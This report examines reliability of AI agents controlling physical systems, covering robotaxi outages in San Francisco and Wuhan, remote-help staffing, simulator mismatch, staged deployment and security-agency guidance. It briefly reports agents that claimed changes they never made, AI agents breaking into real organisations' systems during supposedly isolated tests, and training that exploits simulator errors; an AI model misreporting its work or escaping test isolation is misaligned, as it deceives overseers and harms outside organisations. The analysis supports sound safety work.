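Two agents that share a cloud provider fail together at least as often as the provider does. If the provider is down 0.1% of the time, both agents are down for almost nine hours a year, however reliable their software is. Two model companies may also rent computers in the same data centre. CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can run on the owner's premises or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

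Components that seem independent can fail together if they share a power supply. A local power cut may disable both an on-site server and the router that connects the plant to a cloud agent. A battery that powers only the server won't preserve the connection to the cloud agent.

Redundancy is expensive and uses energy, so Xing and Lin propose adjusting it to the current risk, with fewer backups and checks during stable periods. This would save resources in a plant where danger builds up slowly. It suits sudden shared failures, such as a substation fire, less well because the system may have its fewest backups when they happen.

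### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 30% of the city on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across whole districts. Published accounts don't report any fault in Waymo's cars or their connections, but the outage put hundreds of cars in the same unusual situation at once.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of the day, says that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns. Sometimes the car first requests confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment and says it worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them, and cars stood in the road waiting for replies.

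Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It also reported 1,593 stoppages to the state regulator, each lasting at least two minutes according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), in their accounts of a March 2026 public hearing, report these as more than 1,500 stalled cars. But a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the average was about two long stops per car.

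Waymo's robotaxis crossed many dark traffic signals successfully, but the disruption could still have been severe. There was about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some cars may have stopped elsewhere, such as in a queue. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

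The stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA. One of these was the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes on Waymo's line for emergency services. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that dispatchers spent almost three hours on 31 calls to Waymo that day.

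Waymo eventually paused its service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The company links the pause to the city's request that residents stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie says he called one of Waymo's chief executives and asked the company to remove the cars immediately, according to Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 vehicles and that emergency workers had moved two more.

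The confirmation check was meant to keep each car from making a wrong decision, but it made the whole fleet depend on one limited group of people. Waymo has since updated its software to give cars information about regional outages and let them cross dark junctions more decisively. It also says it has improved staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff and started ranking problems by urgency.

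Those changes address the right problem, but outsiders can't easily check whether they are sufficient. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers the company had per operating car, or when it would have more capacity. They also wouldn't commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software.

### How many people does remote help take?

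The average number of remote workers a fleet keeps busy is

vehicles × requests per vehicle per minute × minutes per request.

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, and each needs one minute of help every two hours. Helping them occupies 1,000 × 1/120 × 1, or about 8 people. If a power cut causes each vehicle to need a minute of help every five minutes, the fleet occupies 1,000 × 1/5 × 1 = 200 people.

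Even on an ordinary day, eight workers aren't enough, because the exact average needed is 8.3 and requests sometimes arrive in bunches. If requests arrive at random and vary in length as simple queueing models assume, the average wait is about 68 seconds with nine workers and 3 seconds with 12. A company that looks only at ordinary days might reasonably choose 12.

During the power cut, 200 requests a minute arrive at first, but the 12 workers can answer only 12 a minute. A backlog builds until most of the fleet is standing still. Each vehicle then gets help about once every 83 minutes (1,000 ÷ 12) and drives for only four minutes before it needs help again. At any moment, about 48 vehicles are moving, 12 are receiving help and 940 are waiting.

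The company could keep 200 trained workers on call, but they would have little to do on most days. It could also reduce the number of requests. If the software can handle nine out of ten dark junctions without a confirmation, the requests would occupy 20 workers instead of 200. Or the company could take vehicles off the road early. With 60 vehicles left, 12 workers can in principle keep up, if the other 940 vehicles can find somewhere to park without help. Ranking requests by urgency can free an ambulance's route sooner, but it doesn't reduce the total work.

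KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide in March 2026, or one for every 43. If all 800 cars in the San Francisco outage had needed a minute of help every five minutes, they would have kept 160 workers busy. The true rate of requests is unknown, so this example only shows how quickly reasonable staffing can become inadequate. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the hearing that the company analyses demand and can increase remote help to match, but on 20 December the increase was evidently too small or too late.

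Some problems also need a person at the scene. San Francisco's fire department told the hearing that remote workers sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle, so firefighters have to do it. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, puts the average time to resolve a stall at about 20 minutes, according to GSMinfo. Since July 2026, California has required that emergency workers be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The rule should shorten the wait on the phone but won't necessarily clear the car sooner.

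### Robotaxi outages in 2026

Remote help is useless if the connection fails, which may be what happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped because of a "system malfunction", according to the police statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026).

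During an outage in Wuhan, Baidu robotaxis stopped where they were instead of pulling over, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Some stood in the middle lane of elevated ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars from behind.

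A column in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the halt to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping in place. Baidu hasn't confirmed this, but if the account is correct, the designers chose a fallback that is sensible on a quiet street but dangerous on a fast road. Bagchi and colleagues note that even highly connected vehicles need dependable perception on board, because wireless links can be slow or unavailable, and that steering and braking can't be moved off the vehicle. A car with these functions on board should have a safer option than stopping in the middle lane.

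Getting help was also difficult. One passenger waited ten minutes for staff who were supposed to arrive in five, then reached customer service through the emergency button and got out. Another says his emergency calls were repeatedly cut off and he called the company's helpline more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The published accounts don't establish whether the failure that stopped the cars also affected the emergency calls.

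Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Chinese regulators stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles and told local governments to review the vehicles' safety, according to unnamed sources cited in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Straits Times). A draft national standard from June 2026 would require vehicles to control themselves safely when the connection is unstable or remote help fails.

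The service partly returned in August. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu still hadn't published the cause of the outage or its technical changes. The cars were back mainly in outlying districts with simpler roads, where another outage would be less disruptive. Their return doesn't show that they can now cope with a lost connection.

Waymo had further trouble in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when its cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of battery power and had to be towed. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports around a dozen stuck vehicles, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* gives a higher number. A stationary car still uses power for its computers and sensors, so waiting, too, is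 a fallback that works only for a limited time.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of the city. Waymo says it tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May over a flooding problem. Reducing the fleet early looks like better containment than in December 2025, but a substation fire, unlike a storm, comes without warning.

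Two days later, Waymo issued another recall because its cars had problems at junctions where people direct traffic, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Power cuts create this situation, and Waymo mentions police directing traffic in its account of the December outage. The earlier software update may have helped the cars cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, but they evidently still had trouble when an officer was directing traffic.

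### Can a person take over in time?

A person who takes over from an agent has to notice the alarm, work out what is happening, decide what to do and act. The time this takes varies widely in experiments with partly automated cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

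A person can take over control within the time the system allows and still make a poor decision. In *Take Over!* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds' warning before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally responded worse.

These drivers were already at the wheel and could see the road. A remote worker first has to understand an unfamiliar scene from camera images, and a plant operator may have many pieces of equipment to check. If the night operator needs five minutes to assess each of the 20 water towers, the operator won't start on the last one for 95 minutes. Any tower that could overflow or run dry sooner needs an automatic fallback, even if the operator makes no mistakes.

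Operators may also notice the problem late. CISA warns that people who rely too heavily on an AI system can miss safety-critical information when the system fails to detect it. False alarms also distract operators and add to their workload. When an AI system controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices them, so CISA recommends thresholds or independent sensor readings that bring a person in earlier.

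Bagchi and colleagues report that people often play a different role in a resilient system than its designers intended. They argue that engineers should account for people's only partly rational behaviour when analysing possible faults. For a handover, this means planning for an operator who first assumes the alarm is false, or who keeps trying to restart the agent while the tower empties.

Operators also lose manual skill without practice. When they adjusted the valves at the ENEOS plant every 15 minutes, they practised dozens of times a shift, but they get almost no practice when an agent runs for years. CISA lists this loss of skill among the risks of depending on AI, and notes that involving people in decisions keeps them trained for emergencies.

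Plants can preserve these skills by running without the agent at planned times. With three shifts a day, one manual shift a month is about 1% of operating time, so it costs roughly 1% of the agent's savings. If five crews each need a monthly turn, the cost rises to 5–6%. Some exercises, in a simulator if necessary, should start without warning, because a crew that knows when the agent will fail doesn't practise noticing the failure.

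## How far do results from simulated agents carry over to real operations?

Most tests of AI agents in industry, including OperAItor and RISE's sawmill, took place in simulators. Testing how an agent handles a failed pump could damage a real plant, and even harmless experiments on physical equipment are slow and take a lot of setup, as *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out. But a simulator contains only what its builders put into it, so it can differ from the real plant. Because of this model mismatch, an agent can do well in the simulator and badly in the plant.

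### What simulators leave out

Suppose an AI agent runs the compressors of a cold store, a warehouse that keeps frozen food at −18°C or below. It cools the store more at night, when electricity is cheap. Engineers trained it in a simulator that calculates how much heat leaks through the walls and how much the compressors remove.

| Missing from the simulator | What happens in the real store | Possible result |
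|---|---|---|
| Wear | Old compressors remove less heat | The agent starts cooling too late on a hot day |
| Missing data | A sensor stops reporting for an hour | The agent treats the last reading as current |
| Timing | Commands take 40 seconds to have an effect | The agent corrects the same error twice |
| Maintenance | A technician takes a compressor apart | The agent relies on cooling that isn't available |
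| Human behaviour | Drivers leave the doors open on busy mornings | Much more warm air gets in than expected |
| Rare faults | Ice blocks a fan | The agent has never practised a response |
| Other agents | An energy-saving agent cuts the power at peak times | The two agents work against each other |

Robot arms are a good example because engineers can measure how a real arm differs from a simulated one. In the simulator from the manufacturer Universal Robots, an arm follows its commands perfectly. According to a student project description from the University of Southern Denmark, the real arm deviates from its commands by an amount that depends on its speed, load and joint positions.

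*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) attributes robots' execution errors to friction, play between gears, bending under load and drift as the robot warms up, and notes that these rarely occur one at a time. Wear also affects some joints more than others. Adding a fixed error to the simulator wouldn't reproduce these effects, so the paper adds each error to the simulated joint where it would arise. The error's effect on the robot's hand then varies with the arm's pose and load.

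The material a robot works on can also differ from the model. In *CAST* (2026), robot arms nailed together a timber frame that the simulation treated as perfectly rigid and straight. Real wood warps, bends and shifts, so the researchers split the job into three parts and tested each movement on the actual frame before running it. The first column needed four nails instead of two, so the researchers added the missing ones by hand and changed the plan for the second column.

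If a simulation slightly overestimates the reliability of each step, it can greatly overestimate the reliability of a long task. *LABIT* (2026), a benchmark for robotic assembly, calculates the reliability of an assembly by multiplying the reliabilities of its steps. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time in simulation, the whole assembly works 60% of the time. If each step works only 90% of the time on the real robot, the assembly works 35% of the time, which is 25 percentage points lower than in simulation.

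For industrial plants, it is hard even to find out what a simulator should include. In *AssetOpsBench*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets. Only one contained work orders or other information about operations, and 53 mentioned how equipment fails. Their benchmark for maintenance agents uses 2.3 million sensor readings from a data centre's cooling equipment and 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use, but the records for the preceding days show zero because the chiller was off. The correct answer is that there isn't enough data. A tidy simulated dataset might never test whether an agent notices this.

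A simulator can still be useful for comparing options. *Sim4RAD* (2026), a toolkit for designing robot arms, warns that the masses and inertias of individual parts may be wrong by tens of percent, so its ranking of designs is more reliable than its absolute figures. Many agent benchmarks are probably also more reliable for ranking agents than for predicting how often each will fail.

### How small errors grow

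A simulator that predicts the next minute well can be badly wrong about the next 20. Suppose it predicts the temperature of a reactor one minute at a time and adds a new error of 0.1 K at each step. Because a hotter reaction releases heat faster, any error already in the prediction grows by 10% per step. After two steps, the total error is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.1 = 0.21 K. After n steps, it is

0.1 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹) = 1.1ⁿ − 1.

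The total error is 5.7 K after 20 steps and about 44 K after 40. If the errors added up without growing, the total after 20 steps would be 2 K.

A more accurate simulator has limited benefit. Halving the error added at each step to 0.05 K also halves the total error after 20 steps, but the total reaches the original 5.7 K only six or seven steps later.

In other processes, errors shrink over time. If the simulated cold store is slightly too warm, less heat leaks into it, which brings its temperature back towards the true value. If 90% of the error remains after each step, the accumulated error never exceeds 1 K.

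Feedback also limits the growth of the error, because a controller that measures the real temperature every minute starts each prediction from a fresh value. A validator that simulates the next half hour before it approves an action can't correct its prediction with new measurements along the way. Engineers should therefore test a simulator over the whole period over which the agent or validator relies on it. In the reactor example, a test of one-minute predictions would find an error of 0.1 K but miss its growth to 5.7 K.

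A language model that calculates temperatures without a simulator can be much less accurate. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz compared a model's predictions for a small heater with the solution of the heater's equations. The difference was 0.09 K after 3 seconds and 3.31 K after 30. It grew at a steady rate because the model predicted the heater would warm about seven times as fast as in the solution. In one example, the model left out heat losses.

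### Why training can exploit a simulator's mistakes

Training by trial and error favours whatever scores best in the simulator, including behaviour that only works because the simulator is wrong. If a cold store's simulated compressors never wear out, an agent can save money by switching them on and off every minute as the electricity price changes. Nothing in training penalises this, but it would soon break real compressors.

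Random errors in a simulator's estimates can mislead engineers too. Suppose they compare 1,000 versions of the agent, each of which would save exactly 10% of the energy in the real store. The simulator's estimates scatter around this figure with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the best-looking version will appear to save almost 20%, but it will still save only 10% in the real store. With ten versions, the best would appear to save about 15%. The overestimate grows as engineers compare more versions. They will overestimate safety in the same way if they choose the version with the fewest simulated accidents.

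A common remedy is to train the agent in many versions of the simulator, with different amounts of wear, insulation and delay, so that a trick that works in only one version scores badly overall. But if none of the versions includes open doors, the agent will still be unprepared for them. It also helps to test the finished agent in a separate simulator or on past records not used in its training.

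### A heater and its digital twin

Vyas and Mercangöz also ran the same task on real equipment and on its digital twin, which allows a rare direct comparison. The equipment was two small laboratory heaters, one with a fan blowing on it. An agent based on GPT-3.5 had to keep their average temperature at a target by setting each heater's power. The researchers compared the agent with a PID controller, the most common type of conventional controller.

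| | Real heaters | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Average time the model took to decide | 34.2 s | 12.5 s |
| Times the agent had to revise a proposal | 59 | 19 |
| Average temperature error, GPT-3.5 | 1.03 K | 0.62 K |
| Average temperature error, PID controller | 0.76 K | 0.21 K |

Both controllers were less accurate on the real heaters. The PID controller was more accurate than GPT-3.5 in both settings, so the ranking carried over, but the size of its advantage did not. GPT-3.5's error was about three times the PID controller's on the twin and about a third larger on the real heaters. The paper's description of the two methods as similar in performance fits the real heaters much better than the twin.

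Timing explains part of the difference. The real heaters kept changing temperature while the model worked, so by the time the agent revised a proposal, the readings no longer matched what it expected. According to the paper, this led to more revisions and longer delays. The researchers paused the twin while the model was planning, so the slowest decision overall, which took 93 seconds on the twin, did no harm.

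The twin was built because results from the real heaters were hard to repeat. The starting temperatures, room conditions and the model's response time varied. Removing this variation is sensible when comparing models, but an agent in a plant has to cope with it. The mismatch between the twin and the real system could also be larger in a plant, which is far more complicated than two heaters with one target. In OperAItor, the twin matched the plant exactly, so that experiment could not measure the effect of a mismatch.

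### Agents that are safe alone and unstable together

Testing each agent separately can miss a danger that arises only when several act on the same thing. Suppose the cold store has ten compressors connected to one refrigerant pipe, each with its own agent. Every agent corrects the pressure in the pipe with a gain of 0.02 per second, using measurements that are 10 seconds old.

A loop of this kind is stable as long as its gain times its delay is below about 1.57. For one agent, the product is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so the agent passes its test easily. When all ten agents are running, each measures the same pressure error and makes a full correction, so their combined gain is 0.2 per second and the product is 2.0. The pressure then swings back and forth, and the swings almost double in size every 38 seconds.

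The system would still be stable with seven agents (1.4), but not with eight (1.6). A pilot project with three compressors would therefore give little warning of the problem.

Cutting each agent's gain to 0.002 would make the ten stable again, but if nine were switched off, the remaining one would correct the pressure very slowly. A better design would have one controller decide the total correction and divide it among the running compressors. This is easy when one company owns all the compressors but harder on a power grid, where ten factories may each buy an agent that responds to the same voltage or price without anyone having tested all ten together.

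### What simulations of several agents test

Recent work on multi-agent systems often studies how well several agents can share one job, rather than whether simulated results carry over to real operations. In one experiment in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins*, one agent reads the state of a simulated mixing process, a second suggests changes, and a third sends commands. *Grid-Agent* (2025) combines language models with numerical software to find and correct problems in simulated power grids. The paper describes this work as an exploration rather than a finished product.

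A tutorial, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), gives an example of such a correction. An agent disconnects a line in a simulated grid and finds that the voltage at two points has risen to 107% and 109% of its normal value, above the 105% limit. It turns down the generators' voltage settings, repeats the power-flow calculation and confirms that all voltages are within limits. This check is useful, but it shows only the state in which the grid settles, not how the voltage swings on the way there or whether a protective relay would have disconnected something first. The example also has no second agent responding to the same voltages.

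*GridAnchor* (2026) points out that earlier researchers trained grid agents to act well but did not verify what the agents told each other during operation. If a forecasting agent reports spare capacity that doesn't exist, the agent that schedules the generators can follow all its rules and still overload a line. Joo and Kim's agents reported changes they had never made, which suggests that this risk is realistic.

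Factories can avoid conflicts between machines by planning for all of them at once. *Google DeepMind’s RoboBallet Cuts Robot Planning Time* describes a learned system that generates collision-free movements for several robots, but it does not establish whether the system will work as well outside the laboratory.

### The robot cell with a zero-collision guarantee

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) makes a stronger claim, a guarantee of "zero collision under the stated assumptions" in a cell where three robot arms assemble parts. Its software assigns each agent a "gear" that determines what it may do, such as observe, suggest, plan or execute. The agents must also agree before some actions go ahead.

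The paper's abstract doesn't list these assumptions, but any proof that robot arms can't collide needs at least the following:

- Each arm is where the software believes it is, within a known margin.
- Messages between the agents arrive in time.
- Each arm can stop within a known distance.
- Nothing else enters the workspace.

The data used in the tests bear mainly on the first of these. Ramaswamy and Wang based the size of their simulated faults on NIST's *Degradation Measurement of Robot Arm Position Accuracy*, for which researchers measured the true position of a UR5, the same type of arm, at different temperatures, loads and speeds. These measured errors make the simulation more realistic, but they can't show how three arms behave when they share a workspace and exchange messages.

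Late messages could easily break the guarantee. If two arms approach each other at half a metre per second each, a message 100 milliseconds late lets them get 10 centimetres closer. In *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, Schildbach (2025) warns that wireless communication suffers from delays, lost data and jamming, and proposes a way for robots to avoid each other without communicating.

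The robot cell's tests were 10,000 simulated runs with randomly chosen conditions (Monte Carlo episodes), and the abstract mentions no trial on physical arms. The software detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent version. The 99.6% is more informative than the comparison, because the single-agent version missed almost every anomaly and was easy to beat. If every run contained one anomaly, the software would have missed about 40.

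Even after 10,000 episodes without a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a cell that completes one assembly a minute, day and night, could have a collision every two or three days. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof, whose assumptions someone would have to check on real robots.

### Six stages between simulator and plant

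Engineers can narrow the gap between simulated and real performance by moving an agent towards live operation in stages, with a clear rule for when it has to return to an earlier stage.

| Stage | Evidence it adds | What should send the system back |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the simulator | It can predict real behaviour that its builders didn't use | Its errors are larger than the safety margin |
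| Replaying past data | The agent can handle real faults, gaps and noise | It misses known faults or proposes something dangerous |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | It works with the real controllers, network and delays | It misses a deadline, or the fallback doesn't take over |
| Silent operation | It can handle current live data | Nobody can explain why it disagrees with the current controller |
| Approved actions | The plant responds to its actions as predicted | The response is different, or operators reject many proposals |
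| Limited authority | It works without a person checking every action | It breaks a limit or triggers more interlocks than before |

To validate the cold store's simulator, engineers could switch off a compressor for 20 minutes and compare how fast the real and simulated stores warm up. They should also compare the simulator's output with records from months they didn't use to build it. Such records cover only the conditions that operators allowed. If the store has always been between −22 and −18°C, engineers can't use them to check the simulator at −28°C, a temperature the agent may choose on a night when electricity is cheap.

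Replaying past data is similarly limited because it can't show the results of actions nobody took. Suppose an operator started extra cooling at 3 p.m. on a hot day, and the agent would have waited until 5. The records show what happened after cooling started at 3, but not whether the food would have thawed if it had started at 5. Replay is therefore a good test of whether an agent recognises faults, but a weak test of how well it controls them.

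A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the plant's actual control computers and network to a simulated plant. Engineers can unplug a cable, delay a message or send a reading in the wrong unit without endangering anything. They have to make sure that the test equipment can't reach the live plant. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that the companies had assumed were isolated.

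During silent operation, the agent receives live data and records what it would do, but it has no connection for sending commands. This shows how often data are missing and how long the agent takes on busy days. But the current controller keeps the store in familiar conditions, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its own decisions.

Approved actions provide the first evidence of how the plant responds to the agent. A person still filters out the worst proposals, which protects the plant but makes the agent's error rate harder to see. Engineers should count the rejected proposals as well as track the results of the accepted ones. An approval rate of 100% could mean that the agent is excellent or that reviewers are approving its proposals without reading them. Adding a few deliberately bad proposals, with a safeguard to block them from taking effect, would help distinguish the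 two.

With limited authority, the agent might control the temperature only within one degree of the usual target, and only during the day, when staff are on site. If it alternates weekly with the old controller, engineers can compare the two in similar weather. They can widen the limits gradually, but by the rule of three, six months without a dangerous action only rules out a rate above about one every two months, so the interlocks and the fallback have to stay in place.

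The type of failure determines how far back in testing the system should go. If the store warms faster than predicted, the simulator is wrong, and retraining the agent in the same simulator won't help. If a command arrives late, engineers should return to the hardware tests. A new version of the model needs at least another replay and another period of silent operation.

### Google's data-centre cooling

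The first version of Google's AI system for cooling its data centres, introduced in 2016, only made recommendations (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, 2018). Managers decided whether to follow them, and Google reported energy savings of about 40% in those cooling systems, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In August 2018, Google announced that the AI system was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres.

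Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the one that would use the least energy while satisfying its safety constraints. The data centre's local control system verified the actions before carrying them out, according to Cooling Post. ITOps Times counts eight safety mechanisms, and ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* adds that a person could take over if an action seemed too risky.

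DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane next tried this approach at two sites that Google didn't run. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the system saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other in live experiments. The researchers describe difficulties with evaluating the system, learning from past data and keeping within constraints, all of which may not appear in a simulator.

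According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 9% saving came from a university campus and the 13% saving from a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Such buildings are harder to cool than a data centre because demand depends on how many people are inside. The savings are smaller than Google's earlier figure, which was measured against a different baseline. The newer tests compared the AI system with Trane's existing controllers in live A/B tests, and the AI system kept the buildings comfortable about as often. This direct comparison makes the 9% and 13% better evidence than a company's report of its own savings.

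The survey also cautions that these were two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because the published descriptions could also fit predictive control. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) calls the system reinforcement learning. Either way, Google let a system with learned components control real equipment, but the case is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than people often assume.

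Later researchers have been cautious about giving such systems more freedom. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that controllers whose reasoning nobody can inspect are hard to deploy in critical infrastructure. It studies small adjustments within fixed limits, using recorded data from the Frontier supercomputer.

### Yokogawa's control of a chemical plant

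The ENEOS tower at Yokkaichi is the best-documented case of learned control moving from a simulator to a chemical plant. The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa and the plant's engineers built a simulator from real plant data and trained the model on it. The engineers reviewed the model's behaviour and, according to Control Global, sent it back for more training if they couldn't easily explain what it did or if the energy benefit was unclear. The six months of operator approval began only after this review.

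Requiring an explanation is a sensible protection against a model that exploits errors in its simulator, since a strange action may be a real discovery or a mistake. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that the trained model moves the two valves in ways no person would think of. During the 35-day trial, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop it.

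These calls qualify the claim that the trial ended without a manual takeover, since the operators were nervous enough to consider one and the result depended partly on the answers they got. The model's good record since then suggests that leaving it on was right, but a count of takeovers measures people's trust as well as the model's performance.

The trial ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022, so it covered only winter. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the model kept the liquid level stable without problems over the year, even though outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Control Global adds that the feed's composition changed from day to day. Plant staff say the model keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and they would like to reduce that to 2%.

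Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the model stayed the same. Its 2023 announcement says that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. Its later account says that a new, more stable version went into operation in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, different versions ran during the trial and the year that followed, and the claim that the model still worked after the plant changed has less support than the announcement suggests. Staff were also working on another version when Yokogawa interviewed them, and planned to return to the current one if the new one didn't work.

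## What do standards, laws and security agencies require?

Before an agent that has passed its tests can run in a plant, the owner must also satisfy the rules that apply there. Laws bind the owner directly, technical standards usually become binding through a law, a contract or an insurer, and guidance from security agencies is voluntary. None of the rules described here bans an AI agent from changing a set point, but the main safety standards allow very little use of language models in protective systems.

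### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA and its partner agencies organised their December 2025 guidance around four principles:

- **Understand AI.** Owners should learn its particular risks, train their staff, and agree with suppliers who is responsible for what.
- **Consider whether AI suits the plant.** Owners should first check whether an established technology would meet the need.
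- **Set up governance and assurance.** Owners should name the people responsible and test the AI system away from production equipment first.
- **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Owners should monitor the system, keep people involved in critical decisions, and plan for its failure.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can produce plausible but false data. They don't define a safety decision. Shutting off a burner when the water is low is clearly one. Raising the steam target is less obviously one, but it can make the low-water trip act more often, so a cautious owner would analyse it as a safety matter too.

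The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI when no person is in the loop. If the AI system only gives advice, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies also want logs to record an AI system under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from an operator's.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back into the plant. This suits an agent that forecasts maintenance. An agent that writes set points needs a way to send commands into the plant, so the owner has to run it inside the plant's network or build a gateway that restricts what it can send. The gateway might accept one number every ten minutes, check it against fixed limits, and reject everything else.

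The guidance suggests that owners have a fallback to conventional or manual control and negotiate the right to switch off AI features in a supplier's product. It is not law, and following it is voluntary. In a 2025 summary, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advises owners to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

### The 2026 guidance on agents and zero trust

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). It deals mainly with agents in ordinary IT systems and refers plant owners to the December guidance. It is stricter than that guidance in one respect, since it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice excludes an agent that sets the temperature of a chemical reactor.

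The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. A person should approve any high-impact action in advance. Owners should expand an agent's authority in steps and reduce it after failures.

Some of the advice suits physical equipment less well. ASD's ACSC recommends that an uncertain agent stop and ask a person by default, but the robotaxis in Wuhan showed that stopping can be dangerous. ASD's ACSC also suggests using a second agent to check tasks against policy. In the OperAItor experiment, a language model that judged proposals was the least effective check, so a plant would need fixed rules as well.

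Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) predicts that compliance expectations will rise and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced the risks. Crowell & Moring is a law firm advising potential clients, but its prediction is plausible because an investigator could easily ask after an accident why the owner ignored published advice.

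The agencies' other main topic in 2026 was zero trust, a security approach that assumes an intruder may already be inside the network and checks every request for access. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns against copying office security into a plant unchanged, because a scan can take an old controller offline and a locked account can keep an operator out in an emergency. It recommends separating control systems from safety systems, so that an intruder who reaches one can't disable the other. An AI agent's account on the control systems should likewise have no access to the safety systems.

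The document's procedure for managing changes may be its most useful part for agents. Before each change, specialists review its engineering, its maintenance, its physical demands on the equipment, and its effects on safety and operations. Management then authorises the change, and staff back up the whole system immediately before and after it. CISA acknowledges that this process is almost always slower than updating office software. It is also much slower than the pace at which AI companies replace their models.

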